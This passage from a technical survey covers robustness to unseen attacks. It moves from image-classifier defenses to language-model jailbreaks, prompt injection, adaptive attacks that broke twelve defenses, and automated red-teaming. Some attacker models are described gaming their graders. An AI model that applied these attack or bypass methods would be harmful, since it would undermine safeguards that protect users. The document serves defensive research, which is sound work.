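Perceptual training alone works poorly against perceptual attacks. The model in the third row was trained with a limit of 1, but its accuracy was only 9.8% against LPA at half that limit. This is probably because training used a faster, weaker search, so it never included the worst pictures within the limit. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 30.8%.

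With a training limit of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy against any of the four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy against L∞ and L2 noise by about 7 points each. The second row is probably the best choice in the table for a developer who cares about the worst case, since accuracy in the fourth row is 3.9 points higher under attack but 12.6 points lower on clean pictures.

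Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal conclude that the penalty generally doesn't reduce clean accuracy when combined with perceptual training. But on larger images, from 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4% while raising UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%.

The two perceptual methods also rank first and second for worst-case robustness on MultiRobustBench. Perceptual training with the penalty has a ratio of 3.30, the record that Dai and colleagues report, and perceptual training alone has 3.04. The 28.8% in the table above is so much higher because it covers only four attack types at one strength each. The third-ranked model, at 2.47, was trained on no attacks and uses a different penalty, on changes to the set of active neurons.

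### Augmentation and generated data

Data augmentation changes training pictures at random instead of searching for the worst change. It takes little compute, but used alone it barely helps against optimized attacks. On ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of about 6% for a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. A standard ResNet-50 had 1.6% and an L2-trained one 13.9%. DeepAugment raised accuracy against random versions of the attacks from 55.2% to 60.2%, but its UA2 was 3.0%.

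Augmentation is more useful together with adversarial training. PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and other intricate patterns. Kaufmann and colleagues added it to L∞ training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone, on a smaller network | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞, limit 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞, limit 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
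| L∞, limit 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix raised both UA2 and clean accuracy at both strengths, which is rare for a robustness method. At 8/255, the combination beats the L2 baseline by 1.6 points of UA2 and 4.8 points of clean accuracy. Part of the benefit may come from training images that resemble the test attacks. Wood, Kaleidoscope and Gabor all lay patterns over an image, and a model trained on thousands of images mixed with fractals has had some training in classifying images despite such patterns. PixMix is not an attack and doesn't break the benchmark's rules, but it might not produce the same gain against attacks that warp the image.

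Generated data makes a similar difference. The two CIFAR-10 models trained on a thousand times more pictures have the highest UA2 scores in the paper's CIFAR-10 tables, at just over 51%, although each was trained against attacks in only one norm. Clean accuracy was 95.2% after L2 training and 92.4% after L∞ training. This approach assumes that better knowledge of ordinary pictures helps a model more than a wider choice of attacks. Generating the pictures and training on them takes extra computation.

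In MultiRobustBench, extra data raised the learned-noise method's average ratio from 63.54 to 67.76. A model trained on L2 attacks with a million synthetic pictures averaged 65.44, higher than learned noise without extra data, even though learned noise had trained on three norms.

Dai and colleagues added synthetic pictures to perceptual training, but this made almost no difference in the worst case. More pictures seem to make a model better at resisting attacks it can already partly resist. They don't help against the attack type it resists least, so an attacker who can choose any type does about as well as before.

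### Large-scale pretraining

A model can also improve against unseen attacks without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 in two ways. It learns from unlabeled pictures before it learns the classes, and it has a new normalization layer. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two at equal size:

| Parameters | V1 clean accuracy | V2 clean accuracy | V1 UA2 | V2 UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
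| About 28 million | 82.1% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% | 84.9% | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 84.3% | 85.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |

V2 gains between 4.7 and 8.5 points of UA2 and about one point of clean accuracy. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new layer. UA2 doesn't keep rising with network size, as ConvNeXt-V2-huge reaches only 17.7%. More labeled images don't raise UA2 much either. Adding the much larger ImageNet-22K dataset when training the 198-million-parameter model raised its clean accuracy to 87.3%, but its UA2 only to 19.2%.

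Adversarial training is still stronger at a given size. A ConvNeXt-base (about 89 million parameters) reached 22.3% after L∞ training with a limit of 4/255, more than twice the 9.7% of the untreated V1 model, but its clean accuracy fell by 7.7 points.

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 on ImageNet, 27.7%. That figure may be too high because Kaufmann and colleagues never ran the eight attacks with the stronger searches that cut the model's L∞ accuracy to zero. Their summary table also lists 27.7% as the model's L∞ accuracy, but the full table lists 15.3%, so someone probably copied the UA2 into the wrong column.

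The choice between pretraining and adversarial training depends on what the attacker can access. Kaufmann and colleagues used one model to craft attacks on 1,000 test pictures, then tested other models on the results. The pretrained ConvNeXt-V2-tiny kept 67.7% accuracy on average over the eight attack types when the attacks were crafted on a ResNet-50, but only 12.2% when the attacker could use ConvNeXt's own gradients. A Swin-small transformer adversarially trained on L∞ attacks kept 50.4% and 21.4%. The pretrained model is therefore better if attackers can only craft pictures on some other model, and the adversarially trained one if they have the weights. The test did not include attackers who send many queries to the model itself, so 67.7% is too optimistic for a public service.

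### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans its input. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defense adds random noise to the incoming picture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;z, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The number aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The added noise should be strong enough to mask the attacker's change but leave enough of the picture for the diffusion model to restore. Too much noise can turn the picture into something else.

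Purification is attractive because no attack appears in training, so in principle every attack type is unseen. But it assumes that cleaning removes the attacker's change more easily than the content of the picture. That is plausible for faint noise, but less so for a warp or large snowflakes. A slightly bent dog or a dog in the snow is itself a plausible picture, so the diffusion model is unlikely to change it back. Purification is also slow, since a hundred cleaning steps mean running a large network a hundred times for every picture.

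Purification is also hard to test. A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of steps, which takes a lot of memory, and a tester who uses an approximation may get a poor gradient. Because the noise is random, a gradient from one run may also be useless on the next. Adaptive attacks therefore compute gradients through all the steps and average them over many runs. When researchers attacked purification this way, they found considerably lower robust accuracy than first reported, partly because the earlier attacks were weak.

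Randomness also helps an attacker who can try again. If an attacked picture gets the wrong label in 5% of runs, the defense will usually pass a single test on it. An attacker who submits the same picture 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Scores for randomized defenses should therefore be reported with the number of attempts the attacker had.

MultiRobustBench excludes defenses with random steps, such as purification, and the ImageNet-UA paper doesn't list a purification defense. Purification therefore has no score to compare with those of the other methods, even though its design depends least on the attack type.

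### How the methods compare

On small pictures, norm-based adversarial training with a large amount of generated data is the strongest choice for average robustness and keeps clean accuracy high. PixMix is an alternative that needs less compute. On full-size photographs, L∞ training of a modern network scores slightly lower than DINOv2, but its score is better supported. Perceptual training with a variation penalty makes the most sense for developers who are most concerned about the worst case and can accept more mistakes on ordinary pictures, but even it nearly fails on MultiRobustBench.

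All scores in the table are accuracies in percent. The worst case is either the accuracy against the most damaging attack type ("lowest") or the accuracy when the attacker may choose a type for each picture ("any"). A dash means the sources give no comparable figure. "White-box" means testers ran gradient attacks on the finished model but did not design an attack specifically for the defense.

| Method | Training attacks | Test attacks | Average | Worst case | Adaptive test |
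|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 training, limit 1 | L2 | Eight unseen types, CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | – | White-box |
| L∞ training with PixMix | L∞ | Same eight, CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | – | White-box |
| Learned noise, probably with extra data | L1, L2, L∞ | Same eight, CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | – | White-box |
| L∞ training with generated data | L∞ | Same eight, CIFAR-10 | 51.5 | – | White-box |
| L∞ training with variation penalty, WideResNet | L∞ | Stronger L∞, L2, StAdv and recoloring, CIFAR-10 | – | 14.7 (any) | White-box, with AutoAttack for the norms |
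| Perceptual training with variation penalty, limit 1 | LPIPS | L∞, L2, StAdv and recoloring, CIFAR-10; partly inside the training limit | 49.3 | 28.8 (any) | White-box |
| Perceptual training | LPIPS | Eight unseen types, 100 ImageNet classes | 26.2 | – | White-box |
| Perceptual training with variation penalty | LPIPS | Same eight, 100 ImageNet classes | 29.5 | – | White-box |
| L∞ training of a vision transformer | L∞ | Same eight, ImageNet | 25.8 | 8.1 (lowest) | White-box |
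| DINOv2 pretraining | None | Same eight, ImageNet | 27.7 | 14.2 (lowest) | AutoAttack cut L∞ accuracy to 0; the eight types had only the weaker search |
| TaFD, ResNet-34 | Two norm and five color attacks | The same seven, so none unseen, CIFAR-10 | 60.2 | 34.4 (lowest) | Attack on the group classifier did not lower accuracy |

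## Testing language-model defenses on attacks left out of training

Researchers test language-model defenses on unseen attacks much as they test image classifiers, by training on some kinds of attack and testing on others. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), Obidov, Yu and colleagues describe a defense that rejected 96% of attacks on average after training on fifteen plain harmful requests and fifteen harmless ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used attacks adapted to each defense to break 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in previously reported tests. A high rejection rate is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness when the attacker could adapt to the defense.

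### Threat models that became prominent after 2021

Section 2.2 of the 2021 paper names none of the threat models that now dominate research on language models.

| Threat model | What the attacker does | When research took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Words a forbidden request so that the model answers it | Systematic studies from 2023 |
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions that override those of the application's developer | Defensive prompts around the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, large collections of attacks in 2023 |
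| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read | 2023 |
| Attack through images | Adds a picture that weakens the refusal or carries the harmful content | 2023, with dedicated benchmarks in 2024 |
| Attack through tool results | Plants text in what an agent's tools return, so that the agent sends a message or deletes a file | The AgentDojo benchmark, 2024 |

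Some of the search techniques predate 2021. Universal Adversarial Triggers, which searches for a string of words that changes a model's output on many inputs, dates from 2019, and AutoPrompt from 2020. But after 2021, companies released models that follow instructions from the public, and then connected them to email, files and the web.

A defense against one of these threat models may do little against another. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to harmful text requests raised the jailbreak success rate by 28.13% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model that accepts images. The model often still recognized the request as harmful, since many of its harmful answers included a safety warning.

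### Why text has no natural norm ball

Norm limits are useful for images because a small enough change to the pixels leaves the subject the same. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace one. "Delete the file" and "Don't delete the file" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while translating either sentence into Finnish replaces almost every token and preserves the meaning. A limit on the number of changed tokens would therefore allow the reversal but forbid the translation. Such a limit also doesn't apply when someone plants instructions in a web page, because there is no original text to compare them with.

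The adversarial training formula needs a set S of allowed changes, but nobody can write down that set for text. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that people can use a safety policy to judge whether a particular rewording is still a request for something forbidden, but nobody can efficiently search all such rewordings in advance. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, and attackers find others that the training didn't cover.

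Researchers can define a norm on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let an attacker choose these vectors directly by gradient descent. Without a limit, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length, and a handful of them succeeded almost every time. Capping them at the normal length made the attack weaker but also harder to optimize. However, ordinary users can't submit embeddings, so this norm limit describes an attacker that a company selling access to its model will never face.

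Researchers instead group text attacks into families according to how the attacker produces the text. Obidov and colleagues used nine:

- plain harmful requests, with no attack added;
- human-crafted jailbreaks, in which people disguise the request, for example as role-play;
- PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting the request in light of the target's replies;
- GCG, GCG-M, AutoPrompt, Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), GBDA and PEZ, which use a model's gradients to find a string of tokens to attach to the request.

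This grouping lacks the natural boundaries that a norm has. The last six attacks are all gradient searches, and GCG-M extends GCG to several requests and models at once. A defense that trains on GCG and then resists GCG-M has resisted a close variant of its training attack, much like an image classifier that trains on L∞ noise and is tested on L2 noise.

### The procedure

A convincing test on held-out families has five steps:

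1. Sort the attacks into families, and keep close relatives together.
2. Train the defense on some families, and don't use the others for anything, including the choice of settings.
3. Test on the families left out, report each one separately, and run the undefended model on the same prompts.
4. Count how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, including ones that sound harmful.
5. Attack the finished defense with a method that can react to it.

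The fourth step matters because a model can reject every attack by refusing everything. Obidov and colleagues used a common, low-compute method to fine-tune OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests. The model then rejected 99.95% of attacks, more than their own defense did, but gave a helpful answer to only 1.2% of ordinary harmless requests. For requests that only sound harmful, such as how to shoot a goal in football, they used a standard set of 250 questions.

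As with image attacks, an average also understates how well an attacker can do by choosing the best attack family for each request. Zaremba and colleagues partly corrected for this. They combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks and, for each request, averaged the model's scores over only the worst 10% of its responses. This simulates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request, but not one who invents a new jailbreak.

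### AttentionSwitch

AttentionSwitch leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For each adjusted head, it multiplies the output o by a single number:

$$\hat{o} = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\Big[\ln 5 \cdot \tanh\!\Big(\frac{q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\Big)\Big]$$

Here q is the head's normalized query, a vector the head uses to find relevant information for the current token, and d is the length of q. Training sets w and b. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the defense can scale a head's strength by a factor α between 1/5 and 5. It adjusts 20% of the heads, learning which ones to adjust and how strongly at the same time. It adjusts them only while the model processes the prompt.

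The training data pairs each harmful request with a refusal that the undefended model already tends to give, and each harmless request with the undefended model's normal answer. Obidov and colleagues trained versions on different families, each with fifteen harmful and fifteen harmless examples. They tested each version on 2,115 harmful prompts, 235 from every family. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-7B, OpenChat-3.5-7B, Vicuna-13B and Gemma-3-27B, all fairly small open models and none recent. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

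| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| 15 human-crafted jailbreaks | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 of each | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

The version trained only on plain requests saw no jailbreaks during training, yet it rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% for the version trained on three families. It also refused barely more harmless requests than the undefended models did. This is good evidence that a defense can carry over to other families of fixed prompts, likely because the training strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse rather than teaching it to recognize attacks.

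Both averages include families that the defense trained on. Without the plain requests, the first version's average falls slightly, to 96.1%. Obidov and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on human-crafted and GCG prompts, so those two families weren't strictly unseen either. On the six families that neither version used for training or tuning, the version trained on plain requests rejected 96.4% and the version trained on three families rejected about 97.2%. Training on more families therefore helped a little, which is hard to see from the published averages.

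Six of the nine attack families are gradient searches, which the defense handles better than attacks in natural language. The version trained on plain requests averages about 95.0% when the gradient searches are counted as one family and the plain requests are left out. It does worst on PAIR, at 93.8%, and its lowest result on any one model is 84.7%, for PAIR on DeepSeek-7B.

The undefended models rejected 71.2% of the attacks, so the defense added about 25 percentage points. Some of the attacks were very weak. Against undefended Llama-3.1, PEZ and UAT were less effective than plain harmful requests. The model rejected 95.3% of the PEZ prompts and 97.4% of the UAT prompts, compared with 94.5% of the plain requests.

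### The same defense under adaptive attack

Obidov and colleagues also attacked the defended models directly. Adaptive GCG uses the defended model's gradients to search for token strings, and adaptive PAIR rewrites requests based on the model's answers. The defense was again the version trained on plain requests, so its results on the fixed prompts are a fair comparison. All figures are percentages of attacks rejected.

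| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, fixed prompts | GCG, adaptive | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, fixed prompts | PAIR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 71.5 | 98.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 37.9 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 35.3 | 94.5 | 87.7 | 30.2 | 89.4 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.9 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 47.2 | 99.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 57.9 | 97.5 | 89.4 |
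| **Mean** | **69.5** | **95.6** | **88.9** | **48.9** | **93.8** | **81.5** |

Averaged over both attacks, rejection falls from 94.7% to 85.2%, so the share of attacks that succeed almost triples, from 5.3% to 14.8%. The largest drop is for GCG on DeepSeek-7B, from 92.8% to 71.5%. For PAIR, the largest drop is on Llama-3.1, where the defense appears to raise the rejection rate by 27 points against fixed prompts but raises it by only 7 points when PAIR can respond to the defended model.

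AttentionSwitch still helps. It did better than two rival defenses in nearly every adaptive test, and the undefended models rejected only 59.2% of prompts from the same two attacks. But neither attack was tailored to how AttentionSwitch works. A more demanding test would search for prompts that keep the scaling factors near 1, where the defense does nothing. All nine families are also text jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the defense would work against attacks delivered through pictures, web pages or tool results.

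### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put much more effort into breaking each defense. For each one, they picked the attacks that seemed most likely to work from four kinds: gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model keeps revising its earlier attempts, and human attackers. They also gave the trained attacker model the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

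| Type of defense | Defense | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success against each |
| Added prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% against each |
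| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With these defenses, the attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, was 2% on the same benchmark. In later tests, the rates rose to 95% for the first two defenses and 96% for MetaSecAlign. Those tests used the same kinds of models and tasks, so the difference comes from the attacker.

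MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injected instruction. This works only if the attacker's text has the same effect in both runs. Without any information about the second run, the search broke MELON 76% of the time because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first. When the search was given MELON's design, it aimed for such texts and found them.

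People did better than the programs. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 prompt-injection challenges, and together they beat all 40. Nasr and colleagues directly compared the participants with the automated search on a subset of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, and the participants succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors people because a case counted as broken if any one of hundreds of participants succeeded.

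The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used. AttentionSwitch's adaptive failure rate of 14.8% also doesn't show that it is stronger than these twelve. One of the two attacks behind that figure, GCG, is a type of gradient search that Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable for language models. They recommend methods that work directly on text.

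### Why fixed prompts make an easier test

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a forbidden request, and a defense blocks 990 of them. A tester who draws prompts at random will measure an attack success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually find one of the ten that work. As with the scores for image classifiers, a fixed test measures average performance rather than the worst case an attacker looks for. Leaving a family of attacks out of training makes the test prompts less similar to the training data, but the result is still an average.

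Fixed prompts also become outdated, because they were written or optimized to beat an earlier model, or the same model without the defense. In the AttentionSwitch experiments, the undefended models' rejection rates for GCG and PAIR are identical in the fixed and adaptive tests, which suggests that the fixed prompts came from attacks on the undefended models. A defense can make such a prompt fail just by changing the model slightly, even if a small revision would make the prompt work again. A fixed test set doesn't include the revision an attacker would make after seeing the prompt fail.

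Gilmer and colleagues made the same point about images, stressing that it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Nasr and colleagues found that language-model researchers had mostly forgotten this. Developers tested their defenses either with old lists of jailbreaks or with a standard attack program that used little computation and wasn't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade ago.

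Adaptive tests depend on the tester's skill, so a failed attack may mean that the defense is strong or that the tester gave up too early. Automatic scoring can also make a defense look weaker than it is. When the trained attacker was used against StruQ, which tries to keep a model from obeying instructions hidden in its data, it learned to repeat the target phrase many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This raised the attacker's score without providing evidence of a weakness in StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

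### What limits on access can and can't prevent

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how many resources it would take. They accept that a defense could be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

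A company that runs a model as a service can object that real attackers face tighter limits than these tests impose. It can hide the detector's confidence scores and the model's token probabilities, which some of these attacks used. It can also limit the number of attempts, look for long runs of similar requests, and close accounts.

The objection is reasonable for the automated methods. The original GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize one 20-token string. The trained attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case, or at least 160 queries. An ordinary account that sent the same forbidden request 160 times in slightly different words should be easy to notice.

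Limits on attempts work much less well against skilled people. When Zaremba and colleagues had 40 testers attack OpenAI's o1-preview, the testers needed an average of between 11.0 and 22.6 attempts per success, depending on how long the model reasoned. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker limited to ten attempts would still succeed at least once 61% of the time at the lower average and 36% at the higher. Attackers can also open several accounts, or develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

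For prompt injection, an attacker doesn't need to query the victim's system. They can buy an account with the same service, practice on harmless tasks there, and then publish the finished text on a web page that many agents will read. No limit applies to models whose weights are public, and anyone who downloads a model protected by AttentionSwitch can remove the scaling factors.

A company assessing the risk to its service therefore needs to know how an attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts, while a researcher testing whether a defense can be broken needs the attacker's best result. Publishing success rates at, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would give both what they need, and would show how much of the protection comes from the defense and how much from limits on the number of attempts.

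### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Two methods from 2024 tried to avoid having to list attacks by working on the model's internal activations. One of them, circuit breakers, trains a model so that its activations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful output. Since every successful jailbreak must end in harmful output, the method should in principle work whatever the request looks like. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues nevertheless achieved a 100% success rate against it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model had been trained to disrupt the activations that its training examples produced, and the attackers found requests that led to harmful answers without triggering the disruption.

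Latent adversarial training applies the min-max formula to activations instead of inputs. At each training step, it searches for the small change to the activations that does the most damage, and trains the model to behave well despite it. A norm ball limits the size of the change, which gives the method a bound that text lacks but also the old difficulty of choosing the right one. Nobody knows which changes to the activations a real prompt can cause, so the ball may exclude some attacks and include many changes that no text could produce. None of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke used latent adversarial training, so their results are no direct evidence against it.

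In image research, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed, while generating new attacks against the model throughout training gave real robustness, though only to the kinds of image change used to generate them. The language-model defenses tested, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, were closer to the approach that failed, since they relied mostly on attacks their developers had prepared beforehand.

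### More reasoning at inference time

Zaremba and colleagues proposed defending reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by letting them reason for longer. This requires no attacks in training. They tested it on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 since replaced by newer ones. On many tasks, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against these particular attacks. Unlike most defenses, longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance.

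The clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. In another, it answered questions from a web page into which the attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. On the web-page task, more reasoning cut the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings. Some of the attacks were adaptive, such as a program that revised its attempts up to 25 times.

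Harmful requests were the main exception. When the same kind of program could freely reword a forbidden request, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to how answers were scored. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent, and the model then gave general information that its own policy allowed but the automatic grader counted as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the test can't show that reasoning helps against harmful requests.

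The human testers provide better evidence on that point, since experts judged the results. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so most of the gain came at the two ends of the range. Attacks developed at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the success rate is still far from zero, and Zaremba and colleagues say these models could still be broken.

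Reasoning models can also fail under stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more than 90% of the time, even with Google's Model Armor filter in front of it. They tested the model only at its normal reasoning length, so the result doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help.

Later in 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varying the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As before, longer reasoning helped on some tasks but not others. QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to revealing a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B's resistance to harmful requests stayed at around 70%. The models were explicitly told to ignore other instructions in the data, which probably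 explains much of the gain on injection, because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice and follow that order. The attacks were fixed prompts, so the caveat about other fixed-prompt results applies to these gains too.

The benefit reverses if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained the secret or the harmful text, regardless of the final answer. By that measure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being one that the attacker wants, then the chance that such a token appears among L tokens is at least

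$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much a failure matters depends on the attacker's aim. A password in visible reasoning is a leak, whereas an injected instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because some models call tools while they reason and can carry out a harmful action before the final answer.

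*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model could then handle a new combination of familiar parts by reasoning longer, but would gain little against an attack built from unfamiliar parts. In the paper's experiments, models that were already robust gained the most from additional computation, and model size didn't account for the difference. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable instead of replacing it, and even light fine-tuning on attacked data should increase the robustness gained from each extra token of reasoning.

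## Using trained models to search for new attacks

Developers can test a defense only on attacks that somebody has already found, and people find them slowly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest from late 2025 in which 464 participants tried to plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or about one in 31.

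Automated red-teaming uses a program or a model to search for attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections, and reported that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios from that contest, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, and most of the attacks that such systems find are new only in their wording.

### Attacker, target, judge and reward

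Most systems use three models. The attacker writes an attack, the target responds to it, and the judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge's verdict becomes a reward, a number that is higher for better attacks. Some attackers read this feedback and try again. Others improve through reinforcement learning, which changes their weights to make highly rewarded attacks more likely.

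The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). According to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), a model in that paper generated many attacks, and an evaluator picked out the successful ones or gave feedback for training the attacking model further.

An inaccurate judge can misdirect the search, because the attacker learns to elicit responses that the judge marks as harmful, even if they aren't. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) checked its judge, a majority vote of three language models, against 1,100 responses that people had labeled. With a standard scoring guide, an average of only 66.5% of the responses the judge marked as harmful were harmful, because it counted discussing a topic as helping someone do harm. A stricter guide raised this to 91.3%,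 though the judge missed slightly more of the harmful responses.

OpenAI's attacker models also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one scenario, the target had instructions never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to respond in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues call such tricks common in *GPT-Red* (2026). A count of successful attacks includes these cases unless someone removes them.

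### Why rewarding success alone produces copies

An attacker that maximizes success solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[R(a)]$$

where π is the attacker's probability distribution over attacks and R(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds. If three attacks succeed 60, 50 and 40% of the time, using them equally often gives an average of 50%, while using only the best one gives 60%. The best solution is therefore to repeat one attack forever. This is called mode collapse, and it defeats the purpose of the search. A developer who wants a list of weaknesses gets one weakness many times over, and a model trained on the results learns to resist only that one.

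One remedy is to reward attacks for differing from earlier ones as well as for succeeding, as Beutel and colleagues did in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). Another is to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. In the example, the attacker would use the three attacks 40, 33 and 27% of the time and succeed in about 51% of attempts, 9 percentage points less than if it used only the most successful attack.

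In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker in this second way. Its success rate against a small open model rose from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Success and variety can therefore improve together, at least from a weak starting point. But the published examples are mostly undisguised harmful requests, so the result is little evidence of whether the method can find clever attacks on a well-defended model.

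Another group of methods starts from tricks that people have already posted online. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined one of about 50,500 harmful requests with two of about 13,300 jailbreak tactics, which gives more than 8 trillion combinations, far too many to try. They trained a small network to predict which combinations would work, and gave the best candidates to the attacker as instructions. Against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. A version of the network that favored exploration reached 15.5%, and one that favored what had already worked reached 45.0%. Because every instruction combines known tactics, the search is useful for covering known kinds of attack but unlikely to find a new kind.

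### Searching over attack programs

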